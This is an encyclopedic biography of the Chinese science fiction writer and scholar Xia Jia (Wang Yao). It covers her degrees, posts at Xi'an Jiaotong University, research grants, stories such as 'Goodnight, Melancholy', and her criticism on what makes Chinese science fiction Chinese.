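# Xia Jia (Wang Yao): science fiction writer and scholar of Chinese science fiction

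## Education and university career

Xia Jia (夏笳) is the pen name of Wang Yao (王瑶), a Chinese writer of science fiction and fantasy. She is also a professor of Chinese literature at Xi'an Jiaotong University, and her research is on Chinese science fiction. According to Paper Republic's database entry *Xia Jia 夏笳 王瑶*, she was born in Xi'an in 1984. She began publishing stories in 2004, as an undergraduate.

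In Cigarini and Xia's *Crossing the Boundaries*, an interview that followed a visit to Italy in 2019, Xia explained that she uses the name Xia Jia for science fiction and Wang Yao for academic work. She added that the two identities are not always easy to tell apart. The organisers of a panel on Chinese science fiction had invited her to respond to the speakers' papers, and one of the papers, by an American researcher, was about her own stories. She found this a little embarrassing but also useful, because it gave her another view of her work.

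Her Chinese-language staff page at Xi'an Jiaotong University, *王瑶* (西安交通大学, 2017), lists her academic journal articles under the name Wang Yao but several essays on science fiction for newspapers and general readers under Xia Jia, so a complete search for her criticism has to cover both names. One of the literary works on the page, a 2016 piece in the magazine *Yanhe*, is also listed under Wang Yao.

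The magazine *Science Fiction World* (*Kehuan Shijie*), the Galaxy Award (Yinhe Award) and the Chinese Nebula Award (Xingyun Award) come up throughout her career. *Science Fiction World*, which published much of her early fiction, started in Chengdu in 1979 and in 2006 ran the first serialisation of Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, according to *中国科幻的下一章* (卢, 尹 and 胥, 2026), an article for the Xinhua news agency. The Galaxy Award is the magazine's own prize and reached its thirty-seventh round in September 2026, according to *中国科幻，从书页走向广阔产业* (人民日报 [*People's Daily*], 2026). The Chinese Nebula Award honours science fiction in Chinese and is unrelated to the American Nebula Award.

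### Three degrees

Xia Jia entered Peking University in September 2002 and graduated in July 2006 with a Bachelor of Science in atmospheric sciences. Her department belonged to the School of Physics, which is why The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Xia Jia* describes her as having trained initially as a physicist, although her degree was not in physics. *Science Fiction World* published her first story in April 2004, during her second year.

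She then stopped studying science and took a Master of Arts in film at the Communication University of China, also in Beijing, from September 2006 to July 2009. Her other two degrees are from Peking University. The university's staff pages list the film degree without its thesis, but *Xia Jia*, a short biography on the science fiction site Worlds Without End, gives the title as "A Study on Female Figures in Science Fiction Films". With this thesis she began to study science fiction formally as well as write it.

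She later told Cigarini that for a long time she had objected when people singled her out as a female writer, because in a field with such a masculine tradition the label tended to push a writer to the margins. But she now thinks that a marginal identity, whether of gender, age, class or culture, can help a writer question what everyone else takes as normal, and she credits the American novelists Ursula K. Le Guin and Octavia E. Butler with teaching her this.

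The university's record of her education and employment has no entry for the fourteen months between her film degree and the start of her doctorate. In September 2010 she returned to Peking University, this time to the Chinese department, for a PhD in comparative literature and world literature, which she completed in July 2014. Her English staff page at Xi'an Jiaotong University, *WANG Yao* (2019), gives the main title of her dissertation as *Fear and Hope in the Era of Globalization*. The dissertation examines the cultural politics of Chinese science fiction from 1991 to 2012, by which she means the way stories express and contest ideas about nation, class, modernity and global capitalism.

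Her supervisor was Dai Jinhua, a professor at Peking University and one of China's best-known cultural critics, whose work covers film, popular culture and gender. Cigarini and Xia call Dai an "academic star". Dai's interests closely matched the background of Xia Jia, who had a film degree and had written a thesis on women in science fiction films. Xia Jia continued to write about film after she moved to a literature department. In 2013 the journal *Contemporary Cinema* published her articles on the directors Guy Ritchie and the Wachowskis, and *The Trace of Light and Shadow* (2014), a volume that Dai edited, includes her essay on the time-travel film *Looper*.

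### Student fandom and *Parapax*

Much of her early education in science fiction took place outside the classroom. As a student she joined Peking University's Science Fiction Association, and she later attended several Worldcons, the annual world science fiction conventions. In *Science Fiction is a Way of Thinking that Crosses Frontiers*, an interview for the EU-China International Literary Festival, where she spoke, she argued that Chinese science fiction publishing had grown from almost nothing since the 1990s and that "the most important factor is not capital, but people". She said that nearly all of these people, including writers, editors, translators, researchers and event organisers, had started out in organised fandom, and she counted herself among them.

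This is an insider's account, and she has reason to think well of the clubs that formed her. It does fit her own case, since she was an active fan and a published author several years before she wrote anything academic about the genre.

She also put her film training into practice, writing the screenplay for the 2007 science fiction film *Parapax* and playing the lead, a woman with a separate identity in each of three parallel universes. Most accounts call it a short film, but its listing on Movie Browser, which draws on a user-contributed database, gives a running time of 58 minutes. The listing gives a release date of 12 September 2007, when she was about to begin the second year of her master's course. Its plot summary, which calls *Parapax* a film by an author about authors, describes the entangled lives of a physics professor, a science fiction writer and a young writer. The heroine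 suspects at different points that she is a copy of her real self, that she is a soul trapped inside her own novel, and that she planned everything.

Sources disagree about who directed it. Some biographies credit Xia Jia, while the database Movie Browser names Andrew Wong. The database alone is weak evidence, but an interview that Xia co-signed with Cigarini credits her only with the script and the leading role, so those are the safer credits to give her.

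### Posts at Xi'an Jiaotong University

Xi'an Jiaotong University appointed her to the Chinese department of its School of Humanities and Social Sciences in July 2014, the month she finished her doctorate. The job brought her back to Xi'an, where she had grown up. Her English staff page lists this first post as an assistant professorship, and the Chinese page as "new lecturer" (新讲师). These are almost certainly the same position, since lecturer is the usual grade below associate professor in Chinese universities and the English page describes the post as tenure-track.

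A little over two years later, in the autumn of 2016, she was promoted to associate professor. Xi'an Jiaotong University dates the promotion to September in its English text and to October in its Chinese text. Around this time she was deputy director of the university's research institute for literature and cultural creativity.

From May 2019 to May 2020 she was a visiting scholar in the English department of the University of California, Riverside. She told Cigarini that her research follows Marxist science fiction studies and cultural materialism, an approach that interprets works of culture through the economic and historical conditions that produce them. At Riverside she wanted to read more science fiction from outside the white Anglo-American tradition to see Chinese work in a wider context. She was also preparing a science fiction curriculum to teach in China.

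In June 2020, the month after the visit ended, she became director of the Chinese department. Her title is translated as "Dean" in Xi'an Jiaotong University's *Department of Chinese Language and Literature* (2024) and as "Head" in more recent English-language notices. Both refer to the leadership of one department, although "dean" in English usually means the head of a whole school or faculty.

The date of her full professorship is harder to establish. UCLA's *Crossing the Boundaries* (2021), a page for a recorded talk, lists her as an associate professor in May 2021. This is weak evidence of her rank at that time, because the page's biographical note describes a book of hers as "upcoming in 2020" and so must be older than the page. *Understanding Others, Embracing Difference* (2026), a report from Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University (a separate institution from Xi'an Jiaotong University),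 calls her Professor Wang Yao in its account of a lecture she gave there on 21 May 2026. Urbanomic's undated contributor note, *Xia Jia*, also calls her a professor, as well as head of department.

Her English staff page is better evidence. It is dated May 2019, but someone has updated it since, because it lists an article from a journal's fourth issue of 2021, and it still gives her rank as associate professor. University staff pages are often out of date, so this is not conclusive, but she was probably promoted after that article appeared in 2021 and before May 2026. Some online biographies still call her a lecturer, the rank she held from 2014 to 2016, and she has been promoted twice since.

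### Research grants

The Chinese staff page gives the sums for four funded projects, three of which she led.

| Project | Funder | Period | Sum in yuan | Her role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of Chinese science fiction in the 20th century | National Social Science Fund (key project) | May 2013 – May 2016 | 250,000 | Team member |
| Planning a film on a company's corporate culture | A power-technology company in Shanghai | November 2014 – June 2015 | 100,000 | Leader |
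| Chinese science fiction and the China Dream in the era of globalisation | Shaanxi Province Social Science Fund | September 2015 – September 2018 | 15,000 | Leader |
| Human destinies and Chinese stories in contemporary science fiction | National Social Science Fund (youth project) | June 2017 – June 2019 | 200,000 | Leader |

The largest grant went to a team writing a state-funded history of Chinese science fiction, led by Wu Yan, a scholar of the genre at Beijing Normal University. Xia Jia joined the team in the third year of her doctorate and was responsible for writing the chapter on the 1990s, about 80,000 Chinese characters.

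The company film is missing from the English list of projects, perhaps because it was a commercial commission unrelated to science fiction. The film brought in more than six times as much money as the provincial research grant that followed it. The 2017 youth grant was probably the most important award for her academic standing, since it came from the national fund and made her the project leader.

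Two of the titles use the official political language of the period. Xi Jinping adopted the slogan "China Dream" in late 2012, and "Chinese stories" echoes his call to tell China's story well. Applicants for public funding in many countries borrow the funder's vocabulary, so such titles are a poor guide to what the research argues.

### Teaching

Her English staff page lists her research and teaching areas as science fiction studies, film studies and creative writing. These correspond closely to her doctorate, her master's degree and her own work as an author.

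According to Xi'an Jiaotong University, she received an "excellent" rating in her school's 2015 staff assessment, a second prize in a university teaching competition in December 2017, and a third prize in a July 2018 competition for young teachers at universities across Shaanxi. The university also named her a "top ten academic newcomer" in January 2017, though its English page gives the year as 2016.

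Before she held any of these posts, she taught as a volunteer in a village school in Yunnan Province, in south-west China. She told Cigarini that life there seemed incredibly remote from science fiction. She thought about the experience for seven years before she found a way to turn it into a story, "Waiting for the Cloud", in which a young volunteer brings an imaginary technology into a village classroom to change how the pupils learn. The story came out in September 2015, so she probably volunteered around 2008, during her film degree.

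In the interview, she said it was her duty as a teacher and writer to encourage students and readers to think differently. According to Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, she suggested at the 2026 lecture that aspiring student writers put a new piece of technology into an ordinary family home and watch how their parents or grandparents react.

She has also stayed involved in student fandom as a teacher. She supports the Science Fiction Association at Xi'an Jiaotong University and has advised an alliance of student fans from universities around the city.

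## Fiction from 2004 to the present

Xia Jia's first published story was a comic fantasy about a physicist and a demon. Over the next twenty years her fiction moved closer to everyday life in China, and she came to write mostly about families, old people and lonely people living with machines slightly more advanced than today's. Throughout, she has borrowed freely from older literature.

### "The Demon-Enslaving Flask"

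That first story, "The Demon-Enslaving Flask" (2004), takes a thought experiment literally. In 1871 the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, later known as Maxwell's demon, at a door between two halves of a container of gas. The demon lets fast molecules through to one side and keeps slow ones on the other. One side becomes hotter than the other although nobody has done any work on the gas, which seems to break the second law of thermodynamics.

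In Xia Jia's version the demon is real, and he challenges Maxwell to a bet. Maxwell must set him a problem that has a definite answer. If the demon cannot solve it within 24 hours, Maxwell wins. Otherwise the demon takes everything. Hoping for an easy request, the demon conjures gold coins and promises power and rank. Maxwell sends him into a flask to sort molecules, which hit him like bullets. The demon fails because the second law of thermodynamics holds, and he has to sign a contract to serve Maxwell. He has been losing bets like this for thousands of years, since he met Archimedes.

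In *Gruel Science Fiction*, Zhang and Wang (2015) read the story as a light folk-tale version of Goethe's *Faust*, with a scholar, a devil, a wager and a human victory. Goethe's frightening devil becomes a stammering creature with furry ears and sad yellow eyes who kneads his battered hat. Xia Jia shows her borrowing openly by having Maxwell's wife mention the tale of the fisherman and the genie from the *Arabian Nights*. Zhang and Wang think the demon's repeated defeats, a typical folk-tale device, express pride in the scientific spirit.

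According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, critics argued over whether the story was science fiction when it won a Galaxy Award. The argument against is that its main character is a supernatural being and it has no future technology. According to the encyclopedia, the story contains so many anecdotes from the history of science that it needs footnotes to explain its jokes, but it also belongs to an older Chinese tradition of science fiction that aimed to teach science through fantasy. The ending is another reason to count it as science fiction, since the demon loses because of a law of physics.

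### Porridge science fiction

Readers often divide science fiction into "hard", which keeps close to science and engineering, and "soft", which focuses more on people and societies. Xia Jia jokingly calls her work "porridge science fiction", meaning it is even softer than soft science fiction.

Accounts of the label's origin differ. Zhang and Wang call it her slogan. The writer and translator Ken Liu told Quartz that Chinese fans describe her style this way, and he compared her use of science fiction to Ray Bradbury's. Xia Jia told the EU-China International Literary Festival that it began as a friend's comment on a story she wrote in high school under the influence of the American writer Ted Chiang. She and her friends vaguely sensed that Chiang's work fell somewhere between science fiction and something else, and this ambiguity has fascinated her ever since. Hers is the only first-hand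 account, though she gave it many years later.

The meaning of the label "porridge science fiction" has also changed. Zhang and Wang take their definition from the critic Li Guangyi, who declared in the title of a 2005 review of Xia Jia's story "Carmen" that porridge science fiction had no future. By this definition, the author of a porridge story cares most about expressing their own moods and tastes, and the science can either be a thin background or drive the plot. Zhang and Wang largely agree, and add that solid scientific reasoning is hard to find in Xia Jia's stories.

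Xia Jia told the festival that, to her, the term suggests the openness and diversity that all science fiction should have, rather than a particular style. On the podcast Eating the Fantastic (2017) she also distinguished it from cyberpunk and from slipstream, a kind of fiction between realism and fantasy. Her explanation turns a joke about one writer into a principle for the whole genre, and is partly a defence made with hindsight. Li's definition fits her early, playful stories better but does not account for the social questions in her later ones. The term has since appeared in academic research, including Wang's journal article *Female SF, Porridge SF, and Sinopedia* (2023) and Aymerich's master's thesis in Venice, *I confini del genere fantascientifico cinese*.

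Her use of ghosts and magic follows from the same interest in boundaries. She told Cigarini that she is basically a materialist and does not believe in gods or ghosts, but thinks science has limits and likes to imagine what happens there. Her ghosts and monsters stand for what a society governed by reason and technology has pushed out of sight, and she believes they can change that society. She does not write fantasies in which people use magic to get what they wish for. She also objects when critics praise such stories as metaphors for reality, because they are assuming that realism is the highest form of writing.

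### Travellers and ghosts

Her first longer work, *On the Road* (2009), is fantasy rather than science fiction. It is set in Jiuzhou, a fictional world that several Chinese authors share. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction classes it as a book of linked stories, while the EU-China festival calls it a novel. These descriptions are compatible, because the encyclopedia also calls it a "fix-up", a long work assembled from shorter ones. The Chinese title, *Nilu*, is an old literary word for an inn, so the encyclopedia translates it as "Tavern", although the English title on the cover is *On the Road*.

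Several of her stories from around this time are about people who experience time differently. In "Eternal Summer Dream", an immortal man and a time-traveling woman keep meeting at different points in history. Xia Jia described it to Cigarini as basically a romance, in which she wanted to explore how two radically different people come to understand each other. In "A Time Beyond Your Reach", a naturally slow girl falls for a naturally fast boy and struggles painfully to become visible to him.

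"On Miluo River" is a more personal story, written for Liu Wenyang, a friend and fellow science fiction writer who died in 2007. The story features "T-mail", email that can reach the past and the future. Xia Jia imagined herself in old age, finally able to write to Liu. The title refers to the river in which the ancient poet Qu Yuan drowned himself. Zhang and Wang also find allusions to "Ripples in the Dirac Sea", a time-travel story by the American writer Geoffrey Landis.

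"A Hundred Ghosts Parade Tonight", which *Science Fiction World* published in August 2010, combines ghosts and machines more thoroughly than anything she had written before. It takes place on Ghost Street, a former tourist attraction. The ghosts are the souls of dead people in mechanical bodies, according to Black Gate's review *A to Z*. The only living inhabitant is the narrator, a boy called Ning. According to Writing Atlas' *A Hundred Ghosts Parade Tonight*, a hero named Yan Chixia found him as a baby on the steps of a temple and gave him to a female ghost, Xiao Qian, to bring up. When she was alive, Xiao Qian sold herself piece by piece, and finally her soul, to pay for her own children's medical treatment.

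The names come from "Nie Xiaoqian", a ghost story in Pu Songling's *Strange Tales from a Chinese Studio*. In Xia Jia's version, Xiao Qian is instead a ghost because of poverty and a market in body parts and souls. The technology that turned her into an exhibit also lets her be a mother again, on a street of people the entertainment business has abandoned.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction considers this story far subtler and more mature than "The Demon-Enslaving Flask". One reason is that the reader sees the street through a child's eyes and only gradually learns that it is a run-down theme park in the far future. Suoranta (2023), who studies alienation in Chinese science fiction, used the story as a case study at a conference and connected the genre's mixture of Western and Chinese forms with the critical realism of Lu Xun and other twentieth-century Chinese writers. Xiao Qian's fate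 is a form of social criticism, so Suoranta's reading usefully corrects the idea that porridge science fiction is only about the author's moods.

### Families and machines

Zhang and Wang ended their 2015 article with the reservation that Xia Jia relied too much on other people's texts and on free-floating imagination, and that her most urgent problem was connecting her fiction with reality. But by then she had published two stories about ordinary families in the near future.

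The first was "Spring Festival", published in Chinese in 2013, according to Worlds Without End's *Spring Festival*. Its Chinese title sets it in the Lunar New Year of 2044. The English version has five short scenes, which Writing Atlas' *Spring Festival* summarises. In the first, Lao Zhang and his wife celebrate their son's first birthday with a traditional ceremony in which a baby picks an object that is supposed to predict his future. In the story, his choice fixes his whole path through life, including his nursery, university, house and car. His father is overwhelmed by the cost but determined to pay. Later scenes involve matchmaking clones, a drone that invades people's privacy and an old classmate who attends as a hologram.

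The technology in these scenes mostly intensifies pressures that Chinese families already face, such as the cost of raising a child or the push to marry. StoryBundle notes how little the imagined future differs from the present. Xia Jia says the similarity was deliberate and that she did not mean 2044 as a prediction. In the 2026 lecture that Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University reported, she gave a real example of the kind of change that interests her. During one televised New Year gala, viewers shook their phones to receive digital red envelopes of money, and she recalled that mobile payment spread overnight from the young to their grandparents.

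"Tongtong's Summer" came out in Chinese in March 2014, according to Worlds Without End's *Tongtong's Summer*. Black Gate's *A to Z Review* identifies the magazine as *ZUI Novel*. Tongtong is a young girl whose grandfather, a doctor in his eighties, still works at his clinic every day. After a bad fall, he moves in with her family. Her parents both work, so her father brings home an "Ah Fu", a care robot. The review *Short SF Marathon Day 12* points out that a person elsewhere controls it, so it is not actually a robot. The grandfather later uses the same technology himself, which lets him act in the world again despite his weak body.

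In her interview with Cigarini, Xia Jia described the grandfather as a cyborg who changes humanity's future for the better. She based him on her own grandparents and other old people she knew, who had lived through wars and revolutions without losing hope. She regards them as heroes and objects to the idea that old people are waste. The story is more hopeful than "Spring Festival" because the Ah Fu lets people look after each other from a distance, so the old can give care as well as receive it. People still provide the care, rather than being replaced by a machine.

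### The Chinese Encyclopedia

Since 2015 Xia Jia has been working on the Chinese Encyclopedia, a cycle of linked stories about China in the near future. She plans twelve stories, and *Science Fiction World* published five in 2015. The cycle is also called *Encyclopedia Sinica* in English, in Worlds Without End's *Goodnight, Melancholy*, and *Sinopedia*, in the title of Wang's article.

She explained the plan in her 2026 lecture. The main character is a linguist called only Xiao Wang, or "Little Wang", a common way to address a younger colleague. Wang is also the author's surname. Xiao Wang travels to a different city and meets different people in each story, and Xia Jia wants to use the character to observe how technology quietly changes daily life. A linguist suits this purpose because many of the stories are about whether people and machines can understand each other.

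"Waiting for the Cloud", another story in the cycle, is about a volunteer teacher in a village school. Its imaginary technology is LINGcloud, a floating material made of carbon nanoparticles and water. It can store and send data, take on any shape or colour, and simulate sounds, smells and textures. Xia Jia told Cigarini that what people do with the invention matters as much as the invention itself. She wanted the stories in the cycle to offer possible solutions to real problems, and she chose education for this one.

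A similar invention, "LINGmemorial", appears in "Crossing the River", a story told through online posts about how to remember the dead in a digital age. One part became a separate story, "If on a Winter's Night a Traveler", in which a librarian describes the strange way a group of readers commemorates an obscure poet. The title comes from a novel by Italo Calvino, whom Xia Jia credits with showing her that building stories out of other texts can be playful.

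Xia Jia wrote the very short story "Let's Have a Talk" (2015) in English for the journal *Nature*. A young Chinese linguist meets a talking artificial intelligence. She does not know what it is or what it wants, and she decides to greet it in her mother tongue and suggest a conversation. The linguist's job and background match Xiao Wang's, although the lecture report does not place the story in the cycle.

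The narrator never states her gender, and the illustrator first drew her as a man. Xia Jia wrote to the editor at once, and the journal changed the picture. In 2026 she told an audience that a young Chinese woman in the humanities has her own kind of courage to start a conversation with the unknown.

### "Goodnight, Melancholy"

Xia Jia writes about artificial intelligence at greatest length in "Goodnight, Melancholy", which *Science Fiction World* published in June 2015. The story alternates between two strands, one about a depressed woman who lives alone with two small robots and the other about the mathematician Alan Turing and a conversation program he calls Christopher.

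The woman narrates her own strand and never gives her name. She already has Nocko, a furry robot seal that is learning to talk, when Lindy arrives. The entry in Machine Vision UiB, a research database, wrongly describes Nocko as the newer robot. Lindy is a rabbit the woman sewed herself, with a red cape, button eyes, ears of different lengths and no mouth. A therapist has told the woman to take Lindy for walks because Lindy needs sunlight. The reader slowly realises that the woman is the patient and that caring for Lindy is her treatment.

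When Lindy finally speaks, she repeats what the woman has told her over many nights, addressing her as "you". The speech reveals that the rabbit came from an art class in Bologna, where the woman, as a child, drew her brother alone on a small planet and added a rabbit to keep him company. She rubbed it out because she thought the teacher disliked it. Her therapist has since advised her to treat the self she despises as a child she can learn to love, and the rabbit has become that child.

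In the last part, the narrator takes both robots to a Disney park in Lanzhou and asks a blue hippopotamus to pose for a photograph with them. People too unwell to leave their rooms operate these hippos remotely. Disney introduced them after a young woman wrote in a final online message that she no longer had the strength to visit the park. The narrator and her robots hug the hippo. She later sends its operator the photograph and the contact details of a suicide-prevention group, and by the end of the story she no longer needs Lindy.

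The Turing strand reads like an essay. Xia Jia took most of its facts from Andrew Hodges's biography of Turing, but she invented Christopher, named after Christopher Morcom, a school friend whom Turing loved and who died young. She explains the test that Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine does well if a questioner cannot tell its typed answers from a person's. She then presents the computer scientist Hector Levesque's objection that the test rewards deception. Levesque preferred questions that need an understanding of everyday life. For example, if Kate thanks Anna because her warm hug made her feel better, who felt better? This part of the story has aged, because such questions were hard for the programs of 2015 but are easy for today's.

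Turing also tells Christopher a parable based on his most important proof. In 1936 he showed that no general method can decide whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. In the parable, the police want a machine judge that can always tell machines from humans. Such a judge would know which questions expose a machine, so it could prepare false answers and pass as human. A second judge could change the questions, the first could anticipate the change, and neither would ever be sure of winning. The parable is looser than the proof, which derives a contradiction from a program that does the opposite of whatever a supposed method predicts. It also has a sad second meaning, because the machine hides what it is so that it can live with the human it loves, and in 1952 a British court convicted the real Turing for his relationship with a man.

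Xia Jia then reveals that Christopher follows six simple rules, such as repeating the last few words of a sentence as a question, or saying that it is sad when Turing mentions something bad. In their final conversation, Christopher tells Turing that it loves him, because he has taught it to. The strand ends with a question in Levesque's format about whether Christopher or Alan wanted to hear this answer.

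Machine Vision UiB reads the story as an enquiry into how much intimacy and understanding are possible between humans and artificial intelligence. The two strands lead to different answers. Christopher and Lindy both repeat people's own words back to them, and nothing in the story suggests that either machine understands much. Turing remains alone with Christopher, but the woman recovers, probably because Lindy is part of a treatment that leads her back to other people, including the stranger inside the hippo.

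In a postscript, Xia Jia admits that she sent the Turing sections to friends without telling them they were fiction. Many of them, including programmers and other science fiction writers, believed the sections were true. She apologises and suggests that her friends may have chosen to believe her, as Alan chose to believe Christopher.

### "The AI Story Is Not Done"

Ten years later, in "The AI Story Is Not Done", she wrote about a writer who can no longer produce such a story. The piece came out in September 2025 in Urbanomic's *Machine Decision is Not Final*, a collection on China and artificial intelligence. It is close to her own life. The main character, whom Xia Jia addresses as "you", once wrote about Turing and Christopher and was a visiting scholar in America when the coronavirus pandemic began. But it is still a literary text with scenes and images, and the MIT Press Reader, which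 published an excerpt, calls it a story.

The writer is a week late with a story about AI. She can imagine the AI as a lover, a slave, a prophet or a god, but she cannot believe in any of them. Her trouble began in early 2020, when she was alone in her American apartment and a friend, K, recommended a video game. Its heroine works for a counselling program called Eliza and reads the program's advice to patients word for word. The writer tried every ending, including one with a super AI and one with a virtual paradise, and none satisfied her. She felt as if she were on a glass bridge that had begun to crack. K had also stopped writing.

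The main scene takes place two years later, in a queue for a coronavirus test. People are supposed to stand one metre apart, and she wonders how a mathematical model would achieve this. A formula for fluids seems promising, but a crowd has no equivalent of the constant viscosity that a fluid has at a given temperature and pressure. The crowd includes parents with children, old people in wheelchairs and couples who want to stand close together, and some people push. She remembers a crowd surging in Tiananmen Square when she was a child, with everyone shouting "Don't push!" and nobody able to stop.

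She has recently watched an online talk in which a researcher used models to compare ways of controlling the epidemic. She asked him how he would keep people one metre apart in the queue. He had no answer, but politely promised to consider the matter in future. Her hands shook with anger afterwards. She concludes that technology advances partly by leaving out the problems it cannot handle, which then attract no funding, research teams or students.

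She bases her contrast between intelligence and wisdom on this. AI can answer well-defined questions, but often nobody knows how to frame the question, and that takes wisdom. Maxwell's bet with the demon in her 2004 story also required a problem with a definite answer, and he won easily. In the queue, the difficulty arises before anyone has defined such a problem.

One queue and one talk are too little evidence for a general claim about AI. A model can be useful without predicting every person's behaviour, and the writer herself accepts that every model must simplify. The scene is also set in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and the systems she has in mind are epidemic models and automated controls. The scene works better as an account of her own loss of faith. She had assumed that all the forms she filled in during the pandemic went into one efficient system, but officials gave her vague and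 conflicting answers.

She considers the story her editor probably expects. To make a perfect system, the authorities would have to turn people into perfect components, perhaps with implanted chips that enforce the one-metre rule, and then someone would escape. She rejects this plot because films and novels have used it many times and never show where the person could escape to. At dawn she makes tea, writes to K and apologises to her editor.

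### Chinese collections

Xia Jia has published four books of fiction in Chinese.

| Book | Chinese title | Year | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Road* | 九州·逆旅 | 2009 | Linked fantasy stories |
| *The Demon-Enslaving Flask* | 关妖精的瓶子 | 2012 | Science fiction stories |
| *A Time Beyond Your Reach* | 你无法抵达的时间 | 2017 | Science fiction stories |
| *Xi'an City Is Falling Down* | 倾城一笑 | 2018 | Science fiction stories |

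No catalogue gives all four dates. The EU-China festival names all the books without dating them, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction omits the last two. The 2017 date comes from the interview that Xia Jia co-signed with Cigarini. The Library of Congress's *Xia, Jia, 1984-*, a catalogue record based on the books' title pages, confirms 2012 and 2018.

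## Scholarship on Chinese science fiction

Ken Liu told Quartz that Xia Jia was one of the first people in China, if not the first, to write a doctorate on science fiction. Her English staff page at Xi'an Jiaotong University lists 26 articles, essays and interviews from 2013 to 2021. Seventeen of them appeared between 2015 and 2017, when the success of *The Three-Body Problem* abroad had made editors much more interested in the genre.

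### Fear and hope

Her dissertation, *Fear and Hope in the Era of Globalization*, covered Chinese science fiction from 1991 to 2012. Some years later, she briefly summarized her thinking on the subject for the EU-China International Literary Festival. She began by claiming that science fiction developed alongside capitalist modernity, roughly the way of life that industry, markets and world trade created, and that it shows the contradictions of that life better than any other genre.

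Chinese science fiction developed alongside China's difficult modernisation, so its writers measured their work against the science fiction of richer countries but hoped for a different future from the one those countries had reached. Xia Jia therefore finds in their stories a utopian desire to criticise capitalist modernity and go beyond it.

She concludes that in a time of worldwide crisis, readers should pay more attention to science fiction from countries in an "underdeveloped" position within global capitalism, including China, because it could help them imagine something better. This is the weakest step in her argument, because writers in poorer countries may have more reason to look for alternatives but may not find any. China was also the world's second-largest economy by 2012, so "underdeveloped" is an awkward word for the country that produced most of the books in her study.

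The hope in her title draws on Lu Xun, the most influential Chinese writer of the early twentieth century. As a student in Japan, Lu Xun translated Jules Verne and wrote in an introduction that such books could free readers from superstition and improve their minds. He then gave up science fiction for good. Xia Jia told the festival that he still belongs in the genre's history, because all his life he answered despair about "here" by looking for hope "elsewhere". She takes this idea from the historian Wang Hui, who calls it a "dialectics of hope". She published a survey of Wang's work on Lu Xun in 2017.

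She thinks the same framework can explain *The Three-Body Problem* and Liu Cixin's *The Wandering Earth*, in which humanity uses giant engines to push the planet away from a dying sun. The framework fits *The Wandering Earth* well, but much science fiction, Chinese or not, could be described as a search for hope elsewhere.

### Reading stories as history

Xia Jia told Cigarini that she uses a Marxist approach to explain the history behind Chinese science fiction and to look for its "cultural-political potentials", meaning the changes it might help people imagine.

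In the same interview, she finds China's food-delivery and shopping apps charming and convenient, but she also points to the environmental damage they do and the growing number of workers they bring under the control of global capitalism. She gives similar attention to the industry behind science fiction, which a more purely literary critic might have treated as background. The 1990s system, centred on *Science Fiction World*, was declining as films and other media took over, and she expected the change to alter even what people mean by writing science fiction.

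Xia Jia used the term "national allegory" in the titles of two 2015 publications on Chinese science fiction since the 1990s, an article in the journal *Comparative Literature in China* and an English-language chapter in a book published in Turin. The American Marxist critic Fredric Jameson had used the term in 1986 to argue that fiction from what people then called the third world tells the story of a nation, even when it seems to be about private lives. The critic Aijaz Ahmad replied the following year that no single theory could cover the literature of so many different societies.

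In *The force behind an ascending star*, a profile for *China Daily* (Blair, 2017), Xia Jia said that some people see competition between powerful countries in Liu Cixin's stories of humans against aliens, and with it a sense of crisis caused by globalisation. She also connected the genre's worry about the future of humanity with Chinese people's worry about their own future in a brutally competitive society. She found a further anxiety in Liu's work, about the tension between traditional China and the dream of joining the modern world.

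*The Questionable 'Chinese-ness' of Chinese Sci-Fi* (Sixth Tone, 2022), written by a translator, criticizes foreign readers for treating Liu's aliens as a code for China's place in world politics, even though Liu wrote the first book for a tiny audience of Chinese fans. This objection is fair against anyone who claims to know Liu's hidden message, but weaker against Xia Jia's approach, because a writer can share the anxieties of a period without meaning to write about them.

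In the Cigarini interview, Xia Jia said that science fiction and fantasy give readers an unfamiliar position from which "to reflect on, rather than to reflect" reality. In her view, what people call reality is mostly the dominant ideology that the majority shares. She quoted Jameson's remark that the deepest subject of science fiction may be our own historical present, and added that people who lose their sense of how complicated history was can imagine only simplified futures.

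### "What Makes Chinese Science Fiction Chinese?"

Her best-known essay, *What Makes Chinese Science Fiction Chinese?* (Xia, 2014), presents the historical part of her argument to general readers. It addresses a question that an audience member asked her and other Chinese authors at the 2012 Worldcon in Chicago. Ken Liu translated the essay for Tor.com and reprinted it in his 2016 anthology *Invisible Planets*.

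She begins by saying that the machines, cities and voyages of science fiction came out of industrial capitalism. When the genre reached China in translation at the start of the twentieth century, the country had little of this, so Chinese writers treated science fiction as a dream of what the nation might become. She calls this the "Chinese Dream", meaning "the revival of the Chinese nation in the modern era". People first had to wake from the old dream of being an ancient civilisation to achieve it.

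Her history then gives examples from several periods. In Lu Shi'e's *New China* (1910), a man wakes up in the Shanghai of 1950 and learns that a doctor has invented a medicine for the spirit and a technique for awakening people. These cured the population of opium and confusion, and prosperity followed. After the revolution of 1949, science fiction was meant to teach science and make young people enthusiastic about socialism. A 1958 story by Zheng Wenguang imagines a parade in Tiananmen Square in 1979, where the builders of communism display their achievements, including artificial suns that melt glaciers to water the desert.

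The confidence returned briefly in 1978 with Ye Yonglie's *Little Smart Roams the Future*, a children's book about a marvellous city. But as China modernised, the dreams faded. In a story Ye published in 1987, a man lies awake in an unheated home in Shanghai, thinking of grand schemes to warm the city and rejecting them all as impractical. By the 1990s, Xia Jia argues, the crises of capitalist culture had become part of daily life in China, and writers had to deal with the modern world instead of a dream of it.

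She therefore answers the question in the title historically. She sees no fixed essence in Chinese science fiction and stresses how much its writers differ in age, background, politics and taste. They share the experience of a country that spent a century trying to become modern. She hopes Western readers will find another kind of modernity in their work and imagine other futures because of it.

In the interview with Cigarini, she started the history a little earlier, with *A Future of New China*, which the reformer Liang Qichao began to serialise in 1902. It looks back from 1962 on sixty years of reform that have turned an empire into a modern nation state. She called it the first Chinese science fiction novel and concluded from it that such a future required new citizens, changed in body and mind, as well as new machines. Historians more often call *Tales of the Moon Colony*, which began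 to appear in 1904, the first, because Liang's unfinished novel is mainly about politics. The choice matters to her argument because starting with Liang makes nation-building the genre's original purpose.

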